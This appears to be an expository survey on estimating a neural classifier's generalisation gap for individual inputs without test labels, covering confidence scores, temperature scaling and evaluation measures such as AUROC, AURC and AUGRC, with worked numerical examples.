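# Predicting a neural classifier's generalisation gap on a single input without test labels

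## What is the generalisation gap of a single input?

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. It usually does worse on new inputs than on the examples it learned from, and researchers call the difference its generalisation gap. They mostly measure the gap for a whole network, by averaging over a large test set with known answers. But a network may handle most new photographs as well as the old ones and go badly wrong on a few, and the average doesn't show which ones. A doctor or engineer who has to act on one prediction needs to know about that particular input, and doesn't have the correct answer to check against. Researchers have therefore built a number of methods that estimate the gap for a single input from what the network computes while making its prediction, namely the confidence of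 its output and the activations of its internal units.

### From a picture to a loss

Suppose a network sorts pictures, each given as a list of pixel values, into cats, dogs and foxes. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The results are the layer's activations. The activations of the last hidden layer are called the penultimate features. A final linear step turns them into one score per class, called a logit.

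The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 1.79 for cat, 1.10 for dog and 0 for fox have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat. That probability, 0.6, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard measure of confidence.

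Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the picture in the example shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The loss is zero when the correct class has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A cruder measure is the 0–1 error, which is 0 when the top class is correct and 1 when it is wrong. Since the network predicted a cat, the 0–1 error is 1 whether the picture shows a dog or a fox, while the cross-entropy loss is 1.20 for the dog and 2.30 for the fox.

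### One gap for a whole network

The dataset-level gap is the expected risk minus the mean loss on the training set (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022, *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*). The expected risk is the mean loss over the full distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody knows that distribution, so in practice the mean loss on a labelled test set replaces the expected risk. With 0–1 error, the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. A network that gets every training picture right and 85% of the test pictures has a gap of 15 percentage points.

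Much of the older work tries to predict this number from the training data, without a test set. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) used margins, meaning the distance from each correctly classified training picture's activations at a given layer to the decision boundary, the surface where the correct class and the highest-scoring other class have equal logits. They estimated this distance by dividing the difference between the two logits by the length of that difference's gradient with respect to the activations. They then divided by the overall spread of activations at that layer, because multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the raw distances but not the predictions. Five summary statistics at each of four layers gave 20 numbers per network,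 and they predicted the gap with a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers. Fitting the regression requires networks whose gaps are already known. They used 216 convolutional networks and 216 residual networks (deeper, with shortcut connections) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 324 residual networks for the hundred-class CIFAR-100. On networks left out of the fit, the regression explained 90%, 81% and 96% of the variation in the gap, respectively.

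Ballester and colleagues looked instead at how neurons vary together. They recorded activations over 2,000 training pictures and set the distance between two neurons to one minus the absolute correlation of their activations. Then they raised a distance threshold, joined neurons that were closer than the threshold, and noted the thresholds at which groups merged and at which loops appeared and filled in. They used the averages and standard deviations of those thresholds in a linear regression to predict the generalisation gap. The networks came from a public contest in which Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, asked entrants for code that takes a trained network and its training data and returns one real number, larger for larger gaps. The regression explained 56% of the variation in the gap among 96 networks for CIFAR-10 and 93% among 54 networks for photographs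 of house numbers. On the CIFAR-10 networks, one of the contest's winning entries, which measured robustness to altered training pictures, explained 97%.

Work at this level continues with *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (Florindo and Misturini, 2026), which predicts the gap from how weights change during training. On CIFAR-10, its measure has a Kendall correlation of 0.68 with the true gap, where 1 would mean ranking every pair of networks correctly. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the shape of each class's cloud of penultimate features to predict how well a network's features will work on datasets with new classes. Given two sets of weights for the same architecture, its method picked the better one for a new dataset 73% of the time, against 37% for choosing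 by ordinary test accuracy. This literature calls for some caution, because *Position* (2025) shows that small changes in training that barely affect performance can drastically alter many of its measures.

But even a perfect measure of this sort would not help with a single picture, because its value depends on the network and the training data, which are the same for every picture. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) make the same point about theoretical error bounds in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*. If a bound treats the network as one function, it is the same for every sample. If a network has perfect training accuracy and a gap of 15 points, we can expect about 15 mistakes in 100 test pictures, but we can't tell from the gap which pictures it will get wrong.

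### The gap of one input

To rank pictures one needs a quantity that belongs to the picture. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, who use it to test whether changes in a network's internal evidence go along with failure, define the per-sample generalisation gap of an input x from class c as

gap(x) = loss on x − mean loss on the training examples of class c.

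A positive gap means the network does worse on x than on the typical training example of the same class. The gap can also be negative. If the mean training loss for cats is 0.05 and the network gives a new cat image a probability of 0.99 of being a cat, the image's loss is 0.01 and its gap is −0.04.

Another option is to subtract the mean loss over the whole training set. Averaging these overall gaps across a test set gives exactly the dataset-level gap in loss, whereas averaging class-wise gaps is guaranteed to do so only when each class makes up the same share of the training and test sets. The class-wise version, however, allows for some classes being harder than others. Suppose the network never learned foxes well and has a mean training loss of 0.40 on them, against 0.05 overall. A new fox with a loss of 0.50 has an overall gap of 0.45 but a class-wise gap of only 0.10, which is unremarkable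 for a fox. The class-wise gap is therefore probably the better choice for detecting inputs unlike the training data, but its allowance for hard classes is of little use to someone who only wants to avoid bad predictions.

The gap also depends on the choice of loss. With 0–1 error and a training error rate of 1%, the gap of any input is either −0.01 or 0.99, so predicting it amounts to predicting whether the network is wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) poses the problem in this form, with an estimator that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each input. Ji and colleagues allow any error function that stays between 0 and 1, which keeps their bounds finite. Cross-entropy gives more information about how wrong a prediction is, but a few confident mistakes can dominate an average.

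The phrase has another meaning in privacy research. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) defines the generalisation gap of a training point as the loss on that point when the model trains without it, minus the loss when the model trains with it. This definition compares two models on the same training point, whereas Deng and colleagues' per-sample gap compares one model's loss on a new point with its losses on training points.

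### Why predicting the gap is nearly the same as predicting the loss

Of the two terms in the definition, only the loss on the input is hard to get. The mean training loss is fixed once training ends, and anyone with the training set can compute it. Subtracting it from every input's loss changes neither the ranking of the inputs nor the loss's correlation with any other quantity.

The training loss is also often close to zero. In their study of margins, Jiang and colleagues show three convolutional networks with training accuracies close to 100% and training losses close to zero, but test accuracies of 55%, 71% and 85%. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) reports that every network in the 2020 contest had about the same, near-zero training loss. Current practice in image classification looks similar. The CIFAR-10 networks of Chou and colleagues all exceeded 99% training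 accuracy, with test accuracies between 88% and 95%. For networks like these, the loss on a new input is nearly equal to its gap. Research on loss prediction, uncertainty and flagging likely mistakes therefore bears directly on the per-sample gap, though little of it uses the term.

A large predicted loss is a less reliable sign of a large gap when the network fits its training data poorly. Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained some networks like this by penalising large weights heavily, which lowers training accuracy and shrinks the gap. If the loss on a new picture is 1.2, the gap is 1.15 when the mean training loss is 0.05, but only 0.1 when the mean is 1.1. The estimator's task is the same in both cases, because it still predicts the loss and subtracts the known training mean.

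In the class-wise version, the mean training loss depends on the class, and the new input's class is unknown. One can use the predicted class's mean, or average the class means using the network's probabilities as weights. Either way, the resulting error is at most the difference between the highest and lowest class means. If those means run from 0.02 to 0.08, the error is at most 0.06, which is small compared with losses of 0.5 or 2.3. The error can be significant if the network has learned one class badly.

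### The realised gap and the expected gap

Return to the picture with probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and let the mean training loss be 0.05 for every class. The gap depends on what the picture shows:

| True class | Probability from the network | Loss | Realised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.25 |

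The realised gap is the value in the row for the true label. A method without the label receives the same pixels, activations and probabilities in all three rows, so it must return the same number for each. The sensible target is therefore the expected gap, which is the average over the possible labels, weighted by how likely each one is.

The network's own probabilities are one possible set of weights for averaging the losses. They give an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90. This is the self-entropy estimate, which equals the true expected loss if the network's probabilities are correct. Subtracting the training term leaves an expected gap of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. This differs from the actual gap by at least 0.30 whichever animal the picture shows, even if the network's probabilities are exactly right.

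The network's probabilities may be wrong. Suppose that among pictures like this one 50% are cats, 20% dogs and 30% foxes. The expected loss is then 1.19 and the expected gap 1.14, so the classifier's own estimate is too low by 0.29. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls the expected loss at an input its point-wise risk and splits it into two parts. The first is the entropy of the true label distribution, here 1.03, which remains however good the model is. The second, here 0.16, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the network's probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Better probabilities would remove this second part, but detecting it requires information that the network's output does not provide.

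The meaning of "pictures like this one" depends on which quantities the estimator uses. Most photographs have one correct label. For a sharp picture of a fox, the true label distribution puts all its probability on fox, so the expected loss given the picture is the realised loss, 2.30. An estimator cannot use this fact unless the quantities it uses distinguish the picture from the cats. Its target is therefore the average loss over all inputs for which those quantities are the same. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) defines a loss predictor as a function that estimates the expected loss at an input, and classifies loss predictors by the information they use: the prediction alone, the prediction and the input features, or both of these and a representation such as the activations of the last few layers. A function that uses more information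 can average over finer groups, and a group's average may then be closer to the losses of its members. Activations could therefore help, but this argument does not show that a given network's activations do.

### Which labels a method may use

A label-free method works without the correct answers for the test inputs, but it may use other labels, and methods differ considerably in how many they require. Confidence scores such as the MSP and the self-entropy estimate require only the labels used to train the network. Making decisions from these scores often requires more labels. For example, *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) estimates accuracy on a new dataset as the share of inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold, with the threshold set on labelled validation data.

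Methods that compare a new input's activations with those of the training set can also use the training labels. Ji and colleagues use them to find where in activation space the network made its training errors, and they choose their method's settings on validation examples, knowing which ones the network classified correctly. Learned loss predictors need the most labelled data. Gollakota and colleagues fit theirs by ordinary regression on labelled examples, with the classifier's actual loss on each one as the target, and the error predictor of Lahlou and colleagues also learns from measured errors. These examples should be held out from the classifier's training, because a network with near-zero training loss makes almost no errors on its training set, which would leave a loss predictor almost nothing to learn from.

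Deng and colleagues' measure, as proposed, does not meet the definition because it requires the test label. It compares the internal evidence for a test input's true class with the average for that class in training. A label-free version has to use the predicted class instead, which differs from the true class on exactly the inputs that the network misclassifies.

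## How is a predicted gap checked against the measured one?

Checking an estimator requires labelled inputs, even though it is meant for unlabelled ones. Researchers therefore hide a test set's labels until the estimator has scored every input. They then compute the actual loss on each input, subtract the mean training loss to get the measured gap, and compare that gap with the estimate.

### The protocol

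In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared several scores for how likely each prediction was to be wrong. Of the 50,000 training pictures, 45,000 were used to train the network and 2,000 to choose which epoch's weights to keep. Three further sets of 1,000 were used to estimate the typical activations of each class, fit the models that combine several scores, and set the thresholds for rejecting a prediction. Gogulapati used the labels of the 10,000 test pictures only after all this was fixed, and found that the network had misclassified 708 of them.

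The network has to stay frozen so that the estimates and the losses describe the same network. The separate sets matter because a picture that helps to define a class's average activations pulls that average towards itself, which makes its own distance from the average too small. A score fitted on such pictures would be based on distances that don't represent those of new pictures.

### Does the estimate have the right size?

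The most direct check is to average the squared or absolute differences between the estimated and measured gaps. Different estimates minimise these two averages. In the earlier example, the picture has probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. If these probabilities are correct and the mean training loss is 0.05, the expected squared error is smallest for an estimate of 0.85, which is the expected gap. The expected absolute error is smallest for an estimate of 0.46, which is the median gap and the gap if the picture shows a cat. Tuning an estimator for absolute error will therefore tend to make it understate the risk of rare, high-loss mistakes.

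Even the ideal estimate of 0.85 has an expected squared error of 0.32 here, because the label varies and the estimator doesn't have access to it. A squared error therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a simple alternative, such as the self-entropy estimate. One can also sort the inputs into groups by estimated gap and compare each group's average estimate with its average measured gap. In a large group, most of the chance variation in the labels cancels out. Gogulapati runs this kind of check, with 15 groups, on scores meant to be probabilities of error.

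The Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of measured gaps against estimates follows a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Deng and colleagues use it because their measure of internal change is not in units of loss, so it can't be meaningfully subtracted from a measured gap. But the correlation stays the same if one multiplies every estimate by ten or adds 3 to it, so a correlation of 1 shows only that some straight-line conversion would turn the estimates into the right gaps. Finding that conversion takes labelled data.

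The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of values. *PERO* (2026), which trains classifiers of encrypted network traffic, reports both for a module that predicts each example's loss. The correlations settle at about 0.5 to 0.6. Of the 16 examples in each batch of 32 with the highest predicted losses, 65% to 70% are also among the 16 with the highest actual losses. This is only a modest improvement on picking 16 at random, which would get 50% on average.

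### Does it put the inputs in the right order?

A doctor who can double-check only 50 of 1,000 scans can choose the riskiest 50 from a ranking alone. With 0–1 error, this ranking task is called failure prediction, and the most common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a network makes three correct predictions with confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.80 and 0.40. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.60 and 0.80, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half.

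Halving every confidence leaves all six comparisons unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the average confidence drops from 0.74 to 0.37, while the accuracy on these five inputs is 0.60. Even a score with an AUROC of 1 can misstate the size of every gap. Confidences can also match the accuracy on average and still rank the inputs poorly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* shows that the usual corrections for overconfidence, which rescale all confidences by one increasing function, rarely change the ranking.

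The AUROC also takes no account of how many mistakes the network makes. Risk–coverage curves do. Imagine accepting predictions one at a time, the most confident first. Coverage is the share of all inputs accepted so far, and selective risk is the share of the accepted predictions that are wrong. Generalised risk divides the same number of accepted mistakes by the number of all inputs, accepted or not. For the five predictions above:

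| Confidence of the last accepted | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | no | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, here 0.197, and lower is better. A network can get a low AURC by ranking its mistakes last or by making few of them. To separate the two, excess AURC subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the same accuracy. If the three correct predictions were accepted first, the five risks would be 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.40, which average 0.13, so the excess is 0.067. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, divides the excess by that of a random ranking. On this scale 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one, and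 the five predictions score 0.25.

The area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC) is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over coverage levels. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, who proposed it, derive a formula for it in terms of the AUROC and the accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

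With an AUROC of 5/6 and an accuracy of 0.6, this gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Joining the points in the table with straight lines, starting from zero, gives the same area. The 0.04 comes from the one misordered pair, and the 0.08 would remain even with a perfect ranking.

These curves usually count errors regardless of severity. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, even if one makes more serious errors. For the per-sample gap, cross-entropy loss is preferable to an error count. The definition of AUGRC allows any loss, but the formula above no longer applies if the loss is not an error count.

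### FD-Shifts and the case against AURC

Until 2022, researchers in four separate fields worked on spotting a classifier's mistakes, and each field had its own tests. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected in particular to the tests for out-of-distribution detection, which measure how well a method tells unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A network may classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly, so a method can pass these tests without being good at finding mistakes.

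Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, compared methods from all four fields on six image datasets and several kinds of distribution shift: corruptions such as blur, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. The classifiers were convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. No method beat the MSP across the whole range. The MSP, or a version of it averaged over repeated runs with some units randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. The out-of-distribution methods did best on pictures very different from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles, but lost their advantage on milder shifts.

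Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC as their main measure because some methods change the classifier itself. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to predict the probability of the true class, had a higher AUROC than the dropout version of the MSP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 the dropout version had an AURC of 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet, meaning fewer undetected mistakes on average. ConfidNet's higher AUROC may partly reflect additional mistakes that were easy to detect.

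Two years later, Traub and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, argued that AURC was the wrong choice. A mistake among the most confident predictions raises the selective risk steeply, because few predictions have been accepted at that point, and it still counts at every higher coverage. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses AURC as an average loss in which each input's weight is minus the logarithm of the share of inputs with higher confidence. Among 10,000 predictions, a mistake at the very top therefore counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle, compared with about twice as much in AUGRC.

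AURC can differ between rankings that have the same AUROC. Suppose one score ranks five predictions from most to least confident with mistakes in second and fifth place, and another puts the mistakes in third and fourth. Both have two of six pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.67 and an AUGRC of 0.16, but their AURC values are 0.30 and 0.25 respectively. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC gave a better score to one method than to another that had both higher accuracy and a better AUROC. A handful of very confident mistakes, out of 446 in total, caused this result, and the images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

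Ranking 13 methods by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. The broader finding of FD-Shifts still held, since no method consistently beat the MSP by AUGRC either, though dropout improved it in most settings. The criticism of AURC seems right for choosing between methods with similar scores. It matters less for someone who accepts only the most confident predictions, because for them a mistake near the top of the ranking really is worse than one in the middle.

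Researchers still have not settled on one measure of ranking. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, which combines the MSP with a distance between activations, mainly use excess AURC but also report AUGRC and AUROC. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 on its data, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) reports that AURC and AUGRC led to the same conclusions. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to test sets that mix familiar and out-of-distribution inputs, using two scores and two thresholds instead of one of each. A good result on any of these measures is evidence that a method can pick out risky inputs. It does not show whether a predicted gap of 0.5 matches a measured gap of 0.5, which such studies rarely test.

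### How a check can mislead

A few very large losses can dominate the Pearson correlation between estimated and measured losses, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose that for 99 inputs the estimates and the losses vary independently around the same mean, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that for the hundredth both are 5 above the mean. The Pearson correlation over all 100 is about 0.96, although the estimator can't distinguish among the other 99. The Spearman correlation is about 0.03. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), which relates losses on documents to the abilities of language models, prefers ranks to Pearson correlations for this reason. Computing the correlation separately for correct and wrong predictions is also useful. Wrong predictions have much larger losses, so an estimator that only tells the two groups apart can reach a high correlation overall.

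**Pooling.** Suppose a test set is half sharp pictures and half blurred ones, and a network gets 95% of the sharp ones and 40% of the blurred ones right. A score based only on whether a picture is blurred has an AUROC of 0.81 on the whole set, but 0.5 within each half, because all the scores there are tied. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) finds the same effect with AI agents. A predictor given only each task's difficulty, with no information about the current attempt, reaches an AUROC of 0.945 over all tasks and exactly 0.5 within a task. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure of a language model's certainty has a pooled AUROC of 0.80 but orders answers to the same question correctly only 58% of the time. Pairs of answers to different questions make up 99% of all pairs, so they almost entirely determine the pooled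 figure.

Pooling groups can even reverse a comparison. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups removes or reverses a trend present in every one of them. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct scores that rank predictions perfectly within each group but use a different range of values for each. If there are two equally common groups and half the predictions in each are wrong, such a score has a pooled AUROC of only 0.75, which is lower than that of a score that reaches 0.80 both within and between groups.

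Four confidence scores were also tested on a residual network for ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption. In 14 comparisons, one score beat the other on every corruption type in the first half of the data. In 10 of these, the second half was enough to show that the same score wins for any mix of corruptions. Three were undecided, and in the last one the other score wins by at least 0.05 on some mix.

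The pooled AUROC is still useful if the classifier will receive sharp and blurred pictures together, because it helps to know that the blurred ones are riskier. A claim about individual inputs also needs the AUROC within each group, so *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports both.

Many estimators have a setting to choose, such as how much weight to give activations relative to confidence. Choosing it on blurred pictures and then testing on blurred pictures will overstate how well the estimator works for anyone who doesn't know in advance which shift to expect. Shin and Kim choose one weight per network on ordinary validation pictures and keep it for all 77 shifted test sets.

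A method that looks up the probability of the true class can compute the cross-entropy loss exactly. Its correlation with the gap would be 1, but this would not show that the method can predict the gap without labels. Less obvious uses of the label, such as the one in the measure of Deng and colleagues, can also inflate a result.

A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is, and the MSP is easy to compute badly. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish values extremely close to 1, so a very confident network produces many ties at exactly 1. On a vision transformer for CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of predictions and lowered the AUROC of the MSP from 0.949 to 0.859. A new method could seem to gain nine points over the MSP just by avoiding the rounding. The baseline can also be suspiciously low for no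 stated reason. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.505 for the MSP on CIFAR-10 with a network of 94% accuracy, where Jaeger and colleagues measured 0.937 at the same accuracy and Gogulapati measured 0.923 at 93%.

Too few training runs can give a misleading result, because training starts from random weights and a different start can change the score. Arunan's own detector scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 in three runs, so a single run could have made it look like a failure or nearly perfect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies small classifiers that read a language model's hidden activations. When one of these classifiers was tested on a different task from the one it was trained on, the standard deviation of its ranking score between runs was 0.10 on one dataset and 0.05 averaged over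 three.

Many studies use the bootstrap, which recomputes a measure on many random resamples of the test set. Traub and colleagues drew 500 resamples, and on most datasets they also averaged over five training runs. The bootstrap shows how much a result depends on which inputs are in the test set, but not how it would change with another training run. Gogulapati's comparison separates its data carefully but uses only one run of one network.

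## How far does the classifier's own confidence go?

The gap estimates that need the least compute use only the network's logits and the probabilities computed from them. They add almost no compute to the prediction itself. A method that also uses hidden activations is worth using only if it estimates the gap more accurately.

### Four scores from one output

The earlier picture, with logits of 1.79 for cat, 1.10 for dog and 0 for fox, has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its MSP is 0.6. One minus the MSP is the implied probability of a mistake, 0.4, which is an estimate of the expected 0–1 error. If the training error rate is 1%, the estimated gap in 0–1 error is 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39.

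The entropy takes all the probabilities into account. It is the sum of each probability times minus its logarithm. This is the self-entropy estimate from earlier, 0.90 for this picture, so it is already in units of cross-entropy loss.

The margin is the difference between the two highest logits, here 1.79 − 1.10 = 0.69. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities, 0.6 to 0.3. If the margin is small, a slight change in the logits can change the predicted class.

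The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which here is −ln(6 + 3 + 1) = −2.30. A higher energy is supposed to mean lower confidence. Unlike the other three scores, the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit does not change the probabilities, the entropy or the margin, but it lowers the energy to −7.30.

With only two classes, the MSP, the entropy and the margin always rank inputs in the same order, but with more classes they can disagree. For example, a picture with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has the same MSP as the picture above. It is riskier by entropy (0.95 against 0.90), because its remaining probability is spread more evenly, but safer by margin (1.10 against 0.69), because its runner-up is further behind.

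### Correcting the size with a temperature

Neural networks are usually overconfident. On 1,000 pictures kept out of training, Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.981, which implies 19 mistakes, but it made 76. Its self-entropy estimates of the loss must have been too low as well. With ten classes and that average confidence, the average entropy can't exceed 0.14, whereas the average test loss was 0.38. The final training loss was 0.007, so the average gap was about 0.37, and the self-entropy estimate could have accounted for at most about a third of it.

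Temperature scaling is the standard correction. It divides every logit by a single number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax function. To choose T, one computes the frozen network's logits on a labelled validation set, tries many values of T and keeps the one that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss. That value then applies to all new inputs. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which reduces overconfidence.

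With T = 2, the logits in the example become 0.90, 0.55 and 0, the probabilities become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.04. This entropy is the expected loss of the rescaled network. To estimate the original network's loss, we weight its losses of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 for the three possible labels by the new probabilities, which gives 1.09. If the mean training loss is 0.05, the estimated gap is 1.09 − 0.05 = 1.04, compared with 0.85 before rescaling.

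The temperature can change the size of every estimate, but it hardly affects their order. Dividing all logits by the same positive temperature T never changes which one is highest, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. With two classes, the MSP depends only on the size of the difference between the logits, and dividing every difference by T keeps the inputs in the same order. With three or more classes, two inputs can swap places. For example, an input with probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 has a higher MSP than one with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, but at T = 2 the first MSP drops to 0.42 and the second only to 0.47.

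Such swaps are too rare or too small to matter much. Kalita and Singh (2026) measured the AUROC of the MSP with and without temperature scaling in 48 runs on four datasets, and the average was 0.876 in both cases (*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*).

A temperature that suits the validation data may not suit new data. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove a condition for calibration to carry over when the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its label probabilities. Among inputs with the same output, the average true label probabilities must be the same in the old and new data. Suppose that, among pictures it classifies with a confidence of 0.8, a network is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones. If two thirds of these pictures are sharp in the validation data, 80% of the predictions are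 correct and the confidence is accurate. If only half are sharp in the new data, 75% are correct and the confidence is too high. If the network were right on 80% of both kinds, its confidence would stay accurate when the mix changed.

### How well confidence ranks mistakes

The use of the MSP for finding mistakes goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), who showed that it separates correct from wrong predictions well above chance. More recent figures come from Kalita and Singh. In their 48 runs, four convolutional networks kept the features they had learned from ImageNet, and only a new final layer was fitted to each dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, a similar set with larger pictures (STL-10), photographs of landscapes and buildings, and retinal scans. These are the average AUROC values:

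| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Scenes | Retinal scans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Entropy | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.782 | 0.870 |
| Energy | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.784 |

The first three scores are nearly interchangeable. Gogulapati also found that the MSP and the entropy ranked the test pictures almost identically on a network trained from scratch. The energy score is clearly worse, which Kalita and Singh attribute to the short training of the final layer, which leaves the overall scale of the logits uncalibrated. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* reports that ReAct and ViM, two popular scores for out-of-distribution detection, also do worse at ranking ordinary mistakes.

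An AUROC of 0.92 is high enough to make MSP useful for finding mistakes. Gogulapati's network made 708 mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures, but only 8 were among the 5,000 predictions with the highest MSP. There were 43 among the top 7,000 and 283 among the top 9,000. Checking the least confident 10% of predictions by hand would therefore find 425 mistakes, or 60% of the total.

Confidence is less informative among predictions that are all confident. In Kalita and Singh's runs, about 600 predictions per run had an MSP of at least 0.90, and about 15 of those were wrong. Within this group the AUROC of the margin was only 0.773. Confident mistakes also produce the largest cross-entropy losses. If a network assigns 99% probability to the wrong class, at most 1% is left for the right one, so the loss is at least 4.6. The MSP may fail to reveal these mistakes because it reduces everything the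 network has computed to one number. In the vision transformer that Shin and Kim analysed, small changes to the penultimate features along 767 of 768 directions barely change the MSP.

Running the same network on slightly altered copies of a picture detected wrong predictions less well than the MSP in Kalita and Singh's experiments. They made six copies of each picture, for example by rotating it by two degrees or adding faint noise, and scored each prediction by how often the class stayed the same and how little the confidence moved. This took seven times as many passes through the network, and the average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the MSP. They explain that a prediction can flip only if its margin is small compared with how far the logits move, and the first pass already gives the margin. Agreement between copies can therefore add something only if the logits of wrong predictions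 move further than those of correct predictions with the same margin. In the experiments they barely did, with an AUROC of 0.515 (chance is 0.5).

Averaging the probabilities over copies of the image worked better than counting disagreements. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the average confidence had an AUROC of 0.939 on 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, against 0.920 for the ordinary MSP. An activation-based method that needs several passes should therefore have to beat this average as well as the MSP.

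On pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, the AUROC of the MSP for the same 14 networks dropped to 0.835. Average confidence on the noisy pictures exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, so a gap estimated from confidence would have been far too small even where the ranking was still usable.

### From single inputs to a whole test set

Researchers also use confidence to estimate how many inputs in a large unlabelled batch the network gets wrong. This is easier than judging each input, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Researchers have tested this use on many more datasets, and the results show how far the confidence value can be trusted after a distribution shift.

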